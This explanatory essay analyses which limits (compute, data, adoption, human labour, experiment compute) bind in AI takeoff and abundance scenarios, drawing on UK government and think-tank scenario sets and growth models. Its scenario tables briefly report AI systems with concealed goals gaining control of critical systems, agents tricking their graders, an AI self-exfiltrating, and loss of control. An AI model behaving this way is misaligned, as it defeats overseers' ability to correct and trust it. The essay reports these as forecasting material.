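# What limits different AI futures: binding constraints in takeoff and abundance scenarios

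## What is a binding constraint, and which AI futures are compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change the economy a little over several decades or a great deal within a few years, and its gains could reach most people or stay with a small group of owners. Governments, research institutes and individual forecasters write detailed accounts of these futures. Nearly all of them accept that something will hold AI back, such as the supply of chips, the years it takes to build a power plant, the caution of regulators or the habits of firms. They disagree about which limit acts first, and that disagreement alone can lead two people who expect equally capable machines to predict very different futures.

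### Scenarios, forecasts and limits

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually given without a probability. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five scenarios to test their plans against, but does not assess how likely each one is.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. When the question asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116. Forecasts that change this much with the wording are hard to plan around, and Sarma and colleagues advise using them mainly to structure scenarios. They point out that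 defence planners prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on its odds.

A binding constraint is a limit whose loosening would change the outcome, while loosening the other limits would change it little or not at all. It differs from a critical uncertainty, which is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows, such as the pace at which AI capability will grow. A constraint can bind whether or not anyone is unsure about it. For example, the whole industry may know to the month how long a factory takes to build, and that time may still determine how soon everything that depends on the factory can happen. Experts may also argue for years over a number that doesn't affect the result.

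The idea of a binding constraint comes from the mathematics of optimisation, and Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) applied it to economic policy in *Growth Diagnostics*. They argued that governments of developing countries have limited political capital and should use it on the few obstacles that matter most, rather than on long lists of reforms. In their model, every distortion, such as a tax or a badly working credit market, has a multiplier, which is the welfare gain from reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring any knock-on effects. A distortion with a multiplier of zero does not bind. The size of a distortion is a poor guide to its multiplier. For example, a country may have very high taxes on foreign borrowing, but if its firms see little worth investing in, abolishing those taxes would do almost nothing for growth, because a shortage of savings is not what limits investment.

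Removing one obstacle can worsen the harm done by another. Suppose tariffs protect both a finished good and its parts. The tariff on the finished good already leads the country to make too much of it. Cutting only the tariff on parts makes production more profitable, so the country makes even more and can end up worse off. Since nobody can work out all such interactions in advance, Hausmann and colleagues recommend ranking obstacles by their direct effects and addressing the largest.

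### The loosening test

The same reasoning applies to accounts of the AI future. A limit binds if loosening it by a stated amount, while the others stay fixed, changes the outcome a good deal, and loosening the others does not change it.

Which constraint is binding depends on the outcome being considered. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute (the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems), the limits of current designs and a shortage of good data. Firms also give AI little autonomy, but because of legal liability, unreliable systems and public hostility rather than limited compute. More chips might therefore speed up capability progress but would do little directly for adoption. Even the effect on capability is uncertain, because the scenario doesn't rank the limits on progress, and extra chips would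 achieve little if the shortage of data were the main one.

The test also requires anyone who expects smooth progress to name an obstacle that is slow to remove. People often say that an easy ingredient of intelligence won't limit the pace because something else will. *Foom and doom 1*, an essay defending the possibility of a very abrupt transition, replies that this can be true of any one ingredient but not of all of them at once, and it finds no candidate for the slow obstacle. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that proposes hardware, data, theoretical insight, or diminishing returns to research, and that thinks a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research from AI that far exceeds human ability. The camp's critics reply that very capable systems would find ways around such obstacles. The dispute is open, but the proposed limits can be measured.

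Mercer-Blackman writes in *Constraints to growth* that the method of Hausmann and colleagues seldom yields priorities when development banks apply it, because analysts can show almost any issue to be a major constraint in some context. Analysts can partly address this by choosing the outcome and the date in advance, and by loosening every candidate constraint by a comparable amount, not just the one they favour.

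### How easily one input replaces another

Scarcity alone does not make a limit bind. It also matters whether something plentiful can do the scarce thing's work, and economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. If the price of AI work falls by 1% relative to the price of human work, firms that minimise their costs raise their ratio of AI work to human work by about s percent. A standard formula connects this number to output. Let A be AI input, L human input and Y output:

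Y = [0.5 A^p + 0.5 L^p]^(1/p), where p = (s − 1)/s

Both inputs start at 1, so Y also starts at 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses this kind of function for technology and human skill, with s = 0.5 as its case of strong complementarity. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses the same family of functions for two kinds of labour used to build AI.

Now let A rise to 100 while L stays at 1. With s = 0.5, p is −1 and the bracket is 0.5/100 + 0.5/1 = 0.505, so output is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. A hundredfold increase in AI input has not quite doubled output, and no further increase can raise it above 2, because the human term alone contributes 0.5 to the bracket. With s = 2, p is 0.5 and the bracket is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so output is 5.5 squared, or 30.25.

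From this point, add 10% to one input at a time. With s = 0.5, more human input adds 9.9% to output and more AI input adds 0.09%. With s = 2, more human input adds 0.9% and more AI input adds 9.1%. The binding input has switched from L to A although the quantities are the same. Other values of s fill in the picture:

| Elasticity s | Output when A = 100, L = 1 | Gain from 10% more L | Gain from 10% more A |
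|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 10 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Very large (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.1% | 9.9% |

A 1% increase in A raises output by about A^p/(A^p + L^p) percent, and a 1% increase in L raises it by about L^p/(A^p + L^p) percent. When p is negative, the first percentage falls as A grows, so adding more of the plentiful input raises output less and less. In the s = 0.5 case, raising L from 1 to 100 would increase output from 1.98 to 100, and the two inputs would then be equally binding.

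The dividing line at s = 1 is specific to this simple formula. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds physical capital as an input. In that model, AI becomes a replacement for labour only when p exceeds 1 − α, where α is the exponent on capital. If α is one third, s must be above 3.

Comparing equal percentage increases can also mislead, because ten percent of A is 10 units here and ten percent of L is a tenth of a unit. When s = 2, a little more human input still adds ten times as much output as the same number of units of AI input. Some definitions of a bottleneck rely on this per-unit measure. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) borrows one from the economist Pascual Restrepo, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when the amount of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without bound. Human input meets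 that definition at s = 2 as well as at s = 0.5, because each extra hour becomes more valuable as AI input grows. But it would be odd to call output held back when AI input alone has multiplied it thirtyfold. The right measure depends on how hard it is to get more of each input. If a tenth of a unit of skilled labour is about as hard to get as ten units of AI input, percentages are the right measure.

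The formula also shows how a binding constraint differs from a critical uncertainty. If s is again 0.5 and nobody knows whether A will be 100 or 1,000, that tenfold uncertainty changes output by less than 1%. L is known to be exactly 1, yet it is the binding constraint. The critical uncertainty is s, since output is 1.98 when s is 0.5 and 30.25 at the other value. But s describes how work fits together and is not a supply that anyone can add to, and the few estimates of it for AI research conflict.

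### Slow progress, takeoff and shared abundance

In a future of slow progress, AI keeps improving at a reduced pace and output grows little faster than before. Slow Burn describes one such future, in which AI systems by 2030 write nearly all code and do well-defined jobs about as well as a competent assistant, while skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. A market correction in 2028 slows growth for a time, and job losses fall mainly on junior roles. Progress is slow relative to the recent pace, but even at the bottom of its capability scale, the Government Office for Science assumes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

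A takeoff is a period in which AI capability or its effects grow much faster than before. In a rapid takeoff with concentrated control, a few firms or a single state also decide who may use the leading systems. In the office's Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The US controls access, China is close behind, and the race between them makes safety a lower priority. The AI systems in this scenario have concealed goals and growing influence over critical systems, so the control may not last. Speed and concentration are separate properties, but Tom Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a faster takeoff makes concentration more likely. AI progress has less time to spread around the world, so fewer actors are likely to matter and one of them has a better chance of a decisive lead.

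Broadly shared abundance is a future in which AI makes goods and services plentiful and most people can obtain them. None of the office's scenarios quite depicts it. Augmented Growth comes nearest on output, with an economic boom, better public services and people still involved in most tasks. Open Frontier comes nearest on access, since many companies compete and prices stay affordable, but its economic gains are modest. In Transformation Economy, productivity rises dramatically, but most of the profit goes outside Britain. Access to AI models also does not guarantee access to what they help produce. For example, a household may use an excellent model for very little money and still be unable to afford a home.

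"Takeoff" refers to how fast output grows, while "abundance" refers to how much output there is and how it is distributed. Output that grows 3% a year is ten times as large after about 78 years; at 20% a year, it takes about 13. Both paths reach the same level, but only the faster one involves a takeoff. To see why distribution matters, suppose ten people each have an income of 1, and their total income rises from 10 to 100. If they share it equally, each has 10. If one person takes the whole gain, that person has 91 and the other nine still have 1 each, although average income is 10 in both cases.

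A takeoff may or may not bring shared abundance, and abundance can also arrive over generations without a takeoff. Slow Burn has neither. The limits on takeoff and on shared abundance may also differ. Factories might set the speed of growth while ownership determines who benefits. If early events lock in who owns what (a case of path dependence), later growth might not undo it.

### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in output

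Writers have often used "takeoff" for two different events. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant a takeoff in capability, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. His categories, as listed by the research group AI Impacts, are defined by how long this passage takes and don't refer to the economy. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

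The economic measure goes back to *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins, because any year in which output doubles also falls within a four-year span in which output at least doubles.

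"Slow" is a misleading label for this, since doubling in four years means economic growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is far off, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano was arguing about the order of events rather than predicting a delay. He claimed that somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI before anybody builds the real thing, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the world.

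Growth can be very steep and still count as a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is the sum of the two. Human output is 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. With a little growth in human output over those four years, the total would have doubled by the time the one-year doubling began.

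Davidson expresses the definition as a ratio between successive doubling times, and calls ratios of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In his historical series, which starts in 5000 BC, no ratio reaches 3, though there may have been one above 4 around the agricultural revolution. His best guess was that AI would bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and that later ratios would settle slightly below 2.

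Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, prefers to look at physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. She suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon, and are not especially worried, think the number will be small. Someone can consistently expect AI to gain a capability soon and the world to change slowly.

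Davidson points out that output can accelerate either more slowly or faster than capability. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced systems out of the economy, and if those barriers fell only over decades, output would take off slowly, long after capability had advanced rapidly. Or firms might adopt more advanced systems with less delay, in which case output would accelerate faster than capability. Dangerous capabilities may also exist well before economic statistics reflect them, and Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders could see little of a fast takeoff inside AI laboratories until the laboratories decide to deploy.

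Physical capital is one reason to expect a gap. In Davidson's growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, raising cognitive labour to infinity multiplies output by only about four, which is two doublings. However quickly those happen, a third requires more machines and buildings, or better technology.

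## How do scenario makers choose the uncertainties that matter?

Physical capital is one of dozens of things that could shape an AI future, along with wars, elections, safety failures and public anger. No set of scenarios can vary them all, so scenario makers usually choose the factors that are both very important and very uncertain, and treat the rest as background.

This rule selects critical uncertainties, so it can miss a binding constraint that nobody doubts, such as the years it takes to build a power station.

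### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts and published them in April 2025. It combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a method for problems that have many interacting parts and can't be reduced to equations. The analyst lists the variables and their possible values, forms every combination, and removes those that make no sense.

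The office chose five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations.

The office then checked whether each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties could coexist. Working in pairs saves effort, because there are only 40 of them and rejecting one removes every combination that contains it. For example, if the analysts decide that extremely capable AI cannot coexist with universal access to the best models, they rule out 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can take 2^3 = 8 sets of values. Thirteen combinations survived in 2023. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each.

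The June 2026 edition keeps the method but has six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each scenario is scored from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Two extremes per uncertainty would now give 64 combinations, and all five scores would give 15,625. The office reports no new count of combinations and no new vote. It rewrote the evidence, revised four of the old scenarios and added a fifth, Augmented Growth, partly to balance the risks with more opportunities. It also groups the five scenarios into three capability trajectories (slowdown, continuation and takeoff) that a department can use on their own.

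Two of the changes came from peer review. The office separated labour displacement from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. It also moved "constraints" from ownership and access to capability, on the grounds that they have "a more direct correlation" with capability. Compute, data and algorithms are now part of the capability question, and the description of the lowest capability score begins with constraints slowing progress.

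The drawback of this approach is that a chip shortage does more than slow research. It also raises the price of using AI and affects who can afford to build it. The office's evidence annex notes that high hardware costs could leave frontier development to a few rich firms, but that constraints severe enough to stall progress could let developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) catch up. Raising the capability score therefore doesn't capture all the effects of having more chips.

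### Which limit holds in each scenario

The Government Office for Science does not name a binding constraint for any scenario, so the table below lists the main limits inferred from the narratives and the evidence annex. It separates limits on capability from limits on its use or economic benefits.

| Scenario | Capability / access / adoption | What slows capability | What limits use, or the gains from it |
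|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 / 3 / 1 | Compute, current designs, specialised data | Legal liability, unreliable systems, public opposition, slow organisations |
| Open Frontier | 1 / 5 / 3 | Compute, after conflict disrupts supply chains | Slow organisations, legal limits, security fears |
| Augmented Growth | 3 / 3 / 4 | Compute and good data | Data centres and electricity; rules and customs that keep people involved |
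| Transformation Economy | 3 / 1 / 5 | Compute and good data | Weak consumer demand; profits that leave Britain |
| Take-Off | 5 / 2 / 4 | Little by 2030 | State control of access; clinical trials and physical work; some shortage of compute |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score and nearly the same description of what AI can do, so capability explains little of the difference between their outcomes. In Slow Burn, AI spreads at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century and adds little to growth. In Open Frontier, it spreads at about the pace of the internet and brings considerable productivity gains. This suggests that adoption matters a great deal at this level of capability, but the scenarios also differ in access, security and cooperation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adoption.

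Open Frontier also illustrates substitution. Conflict makes chips scarce, which restricts the use of the most advanced systems, but firms switch to open-weight models that need less compute. The shortage slows progress at the frontier but barely slows adoption.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both have a capability score of 3, but Transformation Economy is more automated and grows more slowly. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI exceeds what the electricity grid and data centres can support, so organisations ration it. This shortage, along with law and custom, keeps people in most tasks, and growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces workers on a large scale and unemployment reaches recession levels. Consumer spending falls, cancelling almost all the growth Britain expected from advanced AI.

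If the compute shortage in Augmented Growth is protecting jobs, building more data centres could push that world towards Transformation Economy. Hausmann and colleagues warned of such interactions between obstacles. We can't tell from the narratives whether more data centres would have this effect, because they don't specify how much compute matters relative to law and custom.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI capability takes off, but economic growth by 2030 only matches the post-war boom. That is a few percent a year, far too slow to double output in four years. One reason is that AI overtakes human experts only in 2029. Clinical trials also remain a bottleneck, and physical work is automated more slowly than desk work. The office thinks growth could become unprecedented in the 2030s, with the gains going mostly to those who control compute, energy and capital.

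The annex also says that the high-adoption scenarios assume the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, training keeps getting more efficient, and using AI for a job becomes much cheaper than employing a person. The office calls these assumptions highly uncertain. It adds that the scenarios also depend on neither regulation nor a public backlash intervening, Britain keeping its access to the models, and organisations changing how they work. Any of these could be the binding constraint. Organisations still have changes to make, since only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

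### Pace against centralisation

Between August 2024 and April 2025, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gathered 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, and kept nine. They wanted factors in the middle of the causal chain that depended on one another as little as possible. One of the nine is whether AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

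Each of the nine factors is a yes-or-no question, so there are 2^9 = 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. A future's absence from the set is not evidence that it is unlikely, because some were discarded only as irrelevant. For example, the researchers left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, explaining that this outcome was not unlikely but that misuse mattered more to policymakers.

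They also ruled out scenarios in which the US and China enter an arms race but AI research is not automated, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. This choice is open to question, because governments might race because they expect automation, before it happens. In the centre's own arms-race storyline, the US starts its secret programme after an AI model finds previously unknown flaws in widely used software, well before agents have greatly accelerated research.

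Because the centre wanted independent factors, it also excluded several candidates for the binding constraint. It classed chip supply and the shortage of training data as "upstream", because they affect whether AI comes to automate research, and rapid uptake and job loss as "downstream", because they follow from other factors. This avoids counting the same influence twice. But if AI does not automate research in a scenario, the combination of factors does not show whether a lack of chips or of data prevented this, and a government would respond differently to each.

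The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the finished scenarios on a simpler grid of pace and centralisation. The pace axis separates scenarios where automated research drives rapid progress towards general-purpose agents from those where progress levels off and leaves narrower products. The centralisation axis separates scenarios where one dominant actor develops advanced AI from those where several compete. Each of the five scenarios has two endings.

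| Scenario | Main limit | What separates the two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good data runs short, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them | A final giant training run disappoints (A bright winter), or it succeeds and open-weight rivals fuel cybercrime (Decentralised mayhem) |
| Big AI | Compute and capital, which a few American firms control | Europe builds a competitive open alternative (The agent economy), or American rules reach abroad and shut rivals out (Silicon blackmail) |
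| Diplomacy | Caution and agreement between states, after an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control | Researchers learn to detect deception in AI and states license it (Licensed utopia), or safety research lags and rivalry returns (Unstable pause) |
| Arms race | Chips, electricity and the lack of any way to verify a deal | China invades Taiwan (Hot war), or blockades it and both powers step back (Multipolar world) |
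| Take-off | At first, too little compute for experiments and too little real-world data | Self-improving AI ends scarcity (The cognitive revolution), or pursues goals its developers never intended (Loss of control) |

The grid has only four cells, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one and differ for some reason that neither axis shows. The endings also depend on events that neither pace nor centralisation covers, such as a breakthrough in detecting deception or a decision to blockade an island rather than invade it. The centre tells readers that more factors lie behind the scenarios than the two on the grid, but an official who monitored only those two would miss several of the events that separate a good ending from a bad one.

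The scenarios still contain useful detail about limits. In the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario, for example, AI agents have by mid-2026 doubled the speed at which firms develop better algorithms, but overall innovation rises by only 1.5 times because the firms don't have enough compute to run all the experiments the agents could propose.

The Centre for Future Generations also gives each scenario a growth rate for the compute used in the largest training run. This compute initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, with the other scenarios in between. If those rates held for five years, it would grow about 98-fold in Plateau and 525-fold in Take-off, but the centre assumes that growth slows over time, most sharply in Plateau. It took some of its upper limits from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. However, it chose the growth rates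 to match its narratives, so the rates can't be used to test whether compute is what makes the scenarios differ.

Plateau's assumption that general-purpose agents still struggle with long tasks in 2026 already looks dated. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take a person, that length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Software tasks are well defined and easy to check, so AI may lag well behind on other work. Progress could still stall, but probably later than in Plateau and in a different way.

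### Three disagreements and a missing future

For RAND, Sarma and colleagues started instead from what experts disagree about. Their review, which large language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction and checking, identifies three cruxes, or questions on which a different answer would change someone's overall view. The capability crux is how far scaling and current designs can go. The diffusion crux is how quickly AI transforms the economy and society. The takeoff crux, which uses "takeoff" in its capability sense, is how fast capability itself increases.

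Differing definitions of advanced AI explain only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Treating diffusion as a separate question allows for the view that AI will soon match human experts but the economy will absorb it slowly. None of the British scenarios reflects this view, since all three with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges assuming that more capable systems are more reliable, and that reliability brings trust and new uses. It accepts that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is limited, or if law, culture or organisational habits prevent wider use, in which case fewer people would lose their jobs. It also accepts that compute, data, energy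 and infrastructure may be a significant constraint in many futures, including ones where its narratives give them a minor role.

The set also contains no future in which very capable AI is open to nearly everyone, because none of the scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more has an access score above 3. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in broadly shared abundance. The office reasons that the most capable systems will probably need vast amounts of data and compute, which favours a few large companies. That may well be right, but its annex also reports that open-weight models currently match closed ones after about three months, and that it is uncertain how this lag will change. The Centre for Future Generations comes closer to describing widely available, very capable AI in Take-off, where leading firms release powerful models openly and one ending describes an economy beyond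 scarcity.

### What an expert vote can establish

These methods rely on expert judgement at every stage, including which factors to list, which pairs to reject, and which scenarios to keep. A vote records the opinions of a particular panel and does not measure how strongly a factor affects the outcome. The experts in the British case were not trying to measure this, since they were choosing a varied and informative set.

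The scores are judgements as well. Between the two rounds, the Government Office for Science lowered the capability score of the scenario now called Open Frontier from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. It also raised the adoption score of the scenario about mass job losses from 3 to 5, because AI cannot displace workers widely unless many firms use it. Both changes are sensible, but neither follows from a measurement. Slow Burn's access score is 3 in its narrative but 2 in the annex that lists the changes.

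The choice of panel may matter too. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but it added the ending with a long standoff after experts argued that states might act with more restraint. The British office's outside advisers included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Neither organisation reports repeating the exercise with a second panel, so it is hard to know how much each set of scenarios depends on who took part.

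Scenario makers can reasonably reply that they are testing policies, not predicting the future. If a plan fails in one plausible future, it has a weakness that its owners should know about, even if that future is unlikely. Varied scenarios test plans better than close variations on the most likely outcome. The Government Office for Science leaves British government intervention out of its scenarios for a similar reason, because a scenario that already included the government's response would be useless for testing that response.

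The reply also explains why different users should choose different uncertainties. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to plan how the health system would deploy advanced AI, govern it and benefit from it. For this purpose it treated high AI capability, the first uncertainty on the office's list, as given. It therefore used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and varied access, security, adoption and cooperation.

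But a stress test covers only the scenarios in the set. For example, a plan to subsidise the use of AI by small firms looks unnecessary in every British scenario with a capability score of 3 or more, because economic or military pressure already drives rapid adoption. No scenario describes a world where AI is very capable but firms are slow to use it, which is where the subsidy would do most good.

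### What a sensitivity test would add

A sensitivity test carries out the loosening test in numbers, using a model that connects the limits to the outcome.

Suppose the amount of work AI does in 2030 is the smaller of what the installed chips can run and what firms are willing to hand over. If the chips can run 100 units and firms will hand over 60, AI does 60. Doubling the chips adds nothing. Doubling what firms will hand over adds 40, because the chips then limit the work to 100. Doubling both adds 60, so testing one change at a time would miss a third of the possible gain.

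Two scenarios built around chip supply, one with 100 units of chips and the other with 200, would have the same outcome of 60. A panel might still reasonably vote chip supply the more important factor, since it is expensive, contested between states and hard to forecast. As long as firms would hand over fewer than 100 units, their willingness is the binding constraint, so a planner needs to know only whether the amount they would hand over is above or below 100.

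The Government Office for Science recommends further modelling to find out whether technical constraints could prevent the futures it describes. Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analyses of the most influential forecasting models and systematic comparisons of those models' predictions with what happens. They also want forecasts of what would happen under different decisions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a policy would change that chance. They propose observable triggers for revising plans. For example, if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners would need to revisit the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late.

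A model can also mislead. The example with chips and firms allows no substitution, whereas firms in Open Frontier get round a chip shortage by using AI models that need less compute. Some influences are also hard to quantify. The Government Office for Science thinks public trust could be one of the most important factors in adoption, but it has no agreed unit of measurement. Workshops are better for finding such factors, and a model can then rank the ones it can represent.

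## What could stop AI research from speeding itself up?

AI research suits this kind of model because it has only a few main inputs and part of its output is measurable. Leading AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and look for errors. If better systems do more research, and that research produces better systems, progress could accelerate even without more chips. A software intelligence explosion is this kind of acceleration, driven by AI systems improving AI software without matching growth in hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) holds hardware constant to isolate this possibility. Such an explosion would be a takeoff in capability, and growth in economic output might follow much later.

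AI already speeds up AI research a little. Improvements usually get harder to find, so this feedback leads to lasting acceleration only if each improvement enables enough extra research to find the next one.

### The condition for acceleration

Software efficiency is how much a given amount of compute can achieve. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Let r be the number of doublings of software efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces. Cumulative effort includes all the research done so far, so each doubling takes more new work than the one before.

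Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles.

If r = 2, each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency twice, so efficiency doubles once when cumulative research grows by a factor of √2. For a field that has done 100 units of research, the first doubling of efficiency comes at about 141 units and the second at 200. The second takes about 59 units of new work instead of 41, or 1.41 times as much, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes 1.41/2 = 0.71 times as long.

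With r = 0.5, a doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to quadruple, first from 100 to 400 and then from 400 to 1,600. The new work goes from 300 units to 1,200. Twice as many researchers now face four times as much work, so they take twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Total time for endless doublings |
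|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | No finite total |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | No finite total |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5, 10 | About 271 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | About 41 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. But an r just above 1 makes little practical difference for a long time. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 10 years at r = 1, more than 8 years at r = 1.07, and a little over 3 years at r = 2.

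Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model figure comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort.

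Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use a design feature called residual connections, which owes a great deal to earlier computer vision work that a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill suspect the true r may be higher than their estimates, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the AI companies. A broader count would therefore show less growth in effort for the same gains.

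### Why progress must depart from this model

At r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about half a day, and software efficiency would become infinite after 41 months. Progress would have to slow before then. Ho and Whitfill note that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation behind r comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it on research effort that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

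Some kinds of software improvement have a low ceiling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, so it can improve only by a factor of two. Other improvements stop mattering once most of the compute goes to something they don't affect. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, the total falls from 100 to 50 and software efficiency doubles only once. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and while it lasts it may look like the start of an explosion.

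If r is above 1, progress will accelerate for a while, but how far it goes depends on which input runs short. The five obvious candidates are human research labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, training compute, and data.

### Human research labour

If AI does most but not all research tasks, the people who do the rest can become the constraint. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already seen this on a small scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), the constraint there moved to human code review as Claude wrote more of the code. If writing code takes 80% of the time on a project and review takes 20%, making the writing instant would make the project only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

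Tadepalli gives a formula for how much AI can raise research output while some tasks still need people. If a is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (below 1), then even unlimited AI labour can raise output to at most 1/(1 − a)^(1/(1 − s)) times what people would produce alone. At his central value of s = 0.61, automating half the tasks allows about a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows about a 370-fold increase. If tasks can't replace one another at all, the increases are only twofold and tenfold, and come entirely from people concentrating on the remaining tasks.

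Human labour therefore becomes the binding constraint if the share of tasks that AI can do rises too slowly. To estimate how fast it rises, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software rather than hardware. If AI research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, which he assumes, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Each doubling of cumulative research then raises the ceiling set by human labour about 11-fold, far more than the twofold increase needed to keep acceleration going.

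This estimate assumes that task length is a good guide to what AI can't do. But choosing a research direction may take a good scientist an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text the company's coding agents produce, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A few short tasks like these could hold back research long after AI can do almost all the longer ones.

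### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. In the intermediate case where s = 1, doubling the researchers without adding compute multiplies effective research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. This divides the effective value of r by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r below 1.

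If s is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a fixed limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case with s of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. At that rate, a decade of progress would take four months, so takeoff could still be very rapid despite the limit.

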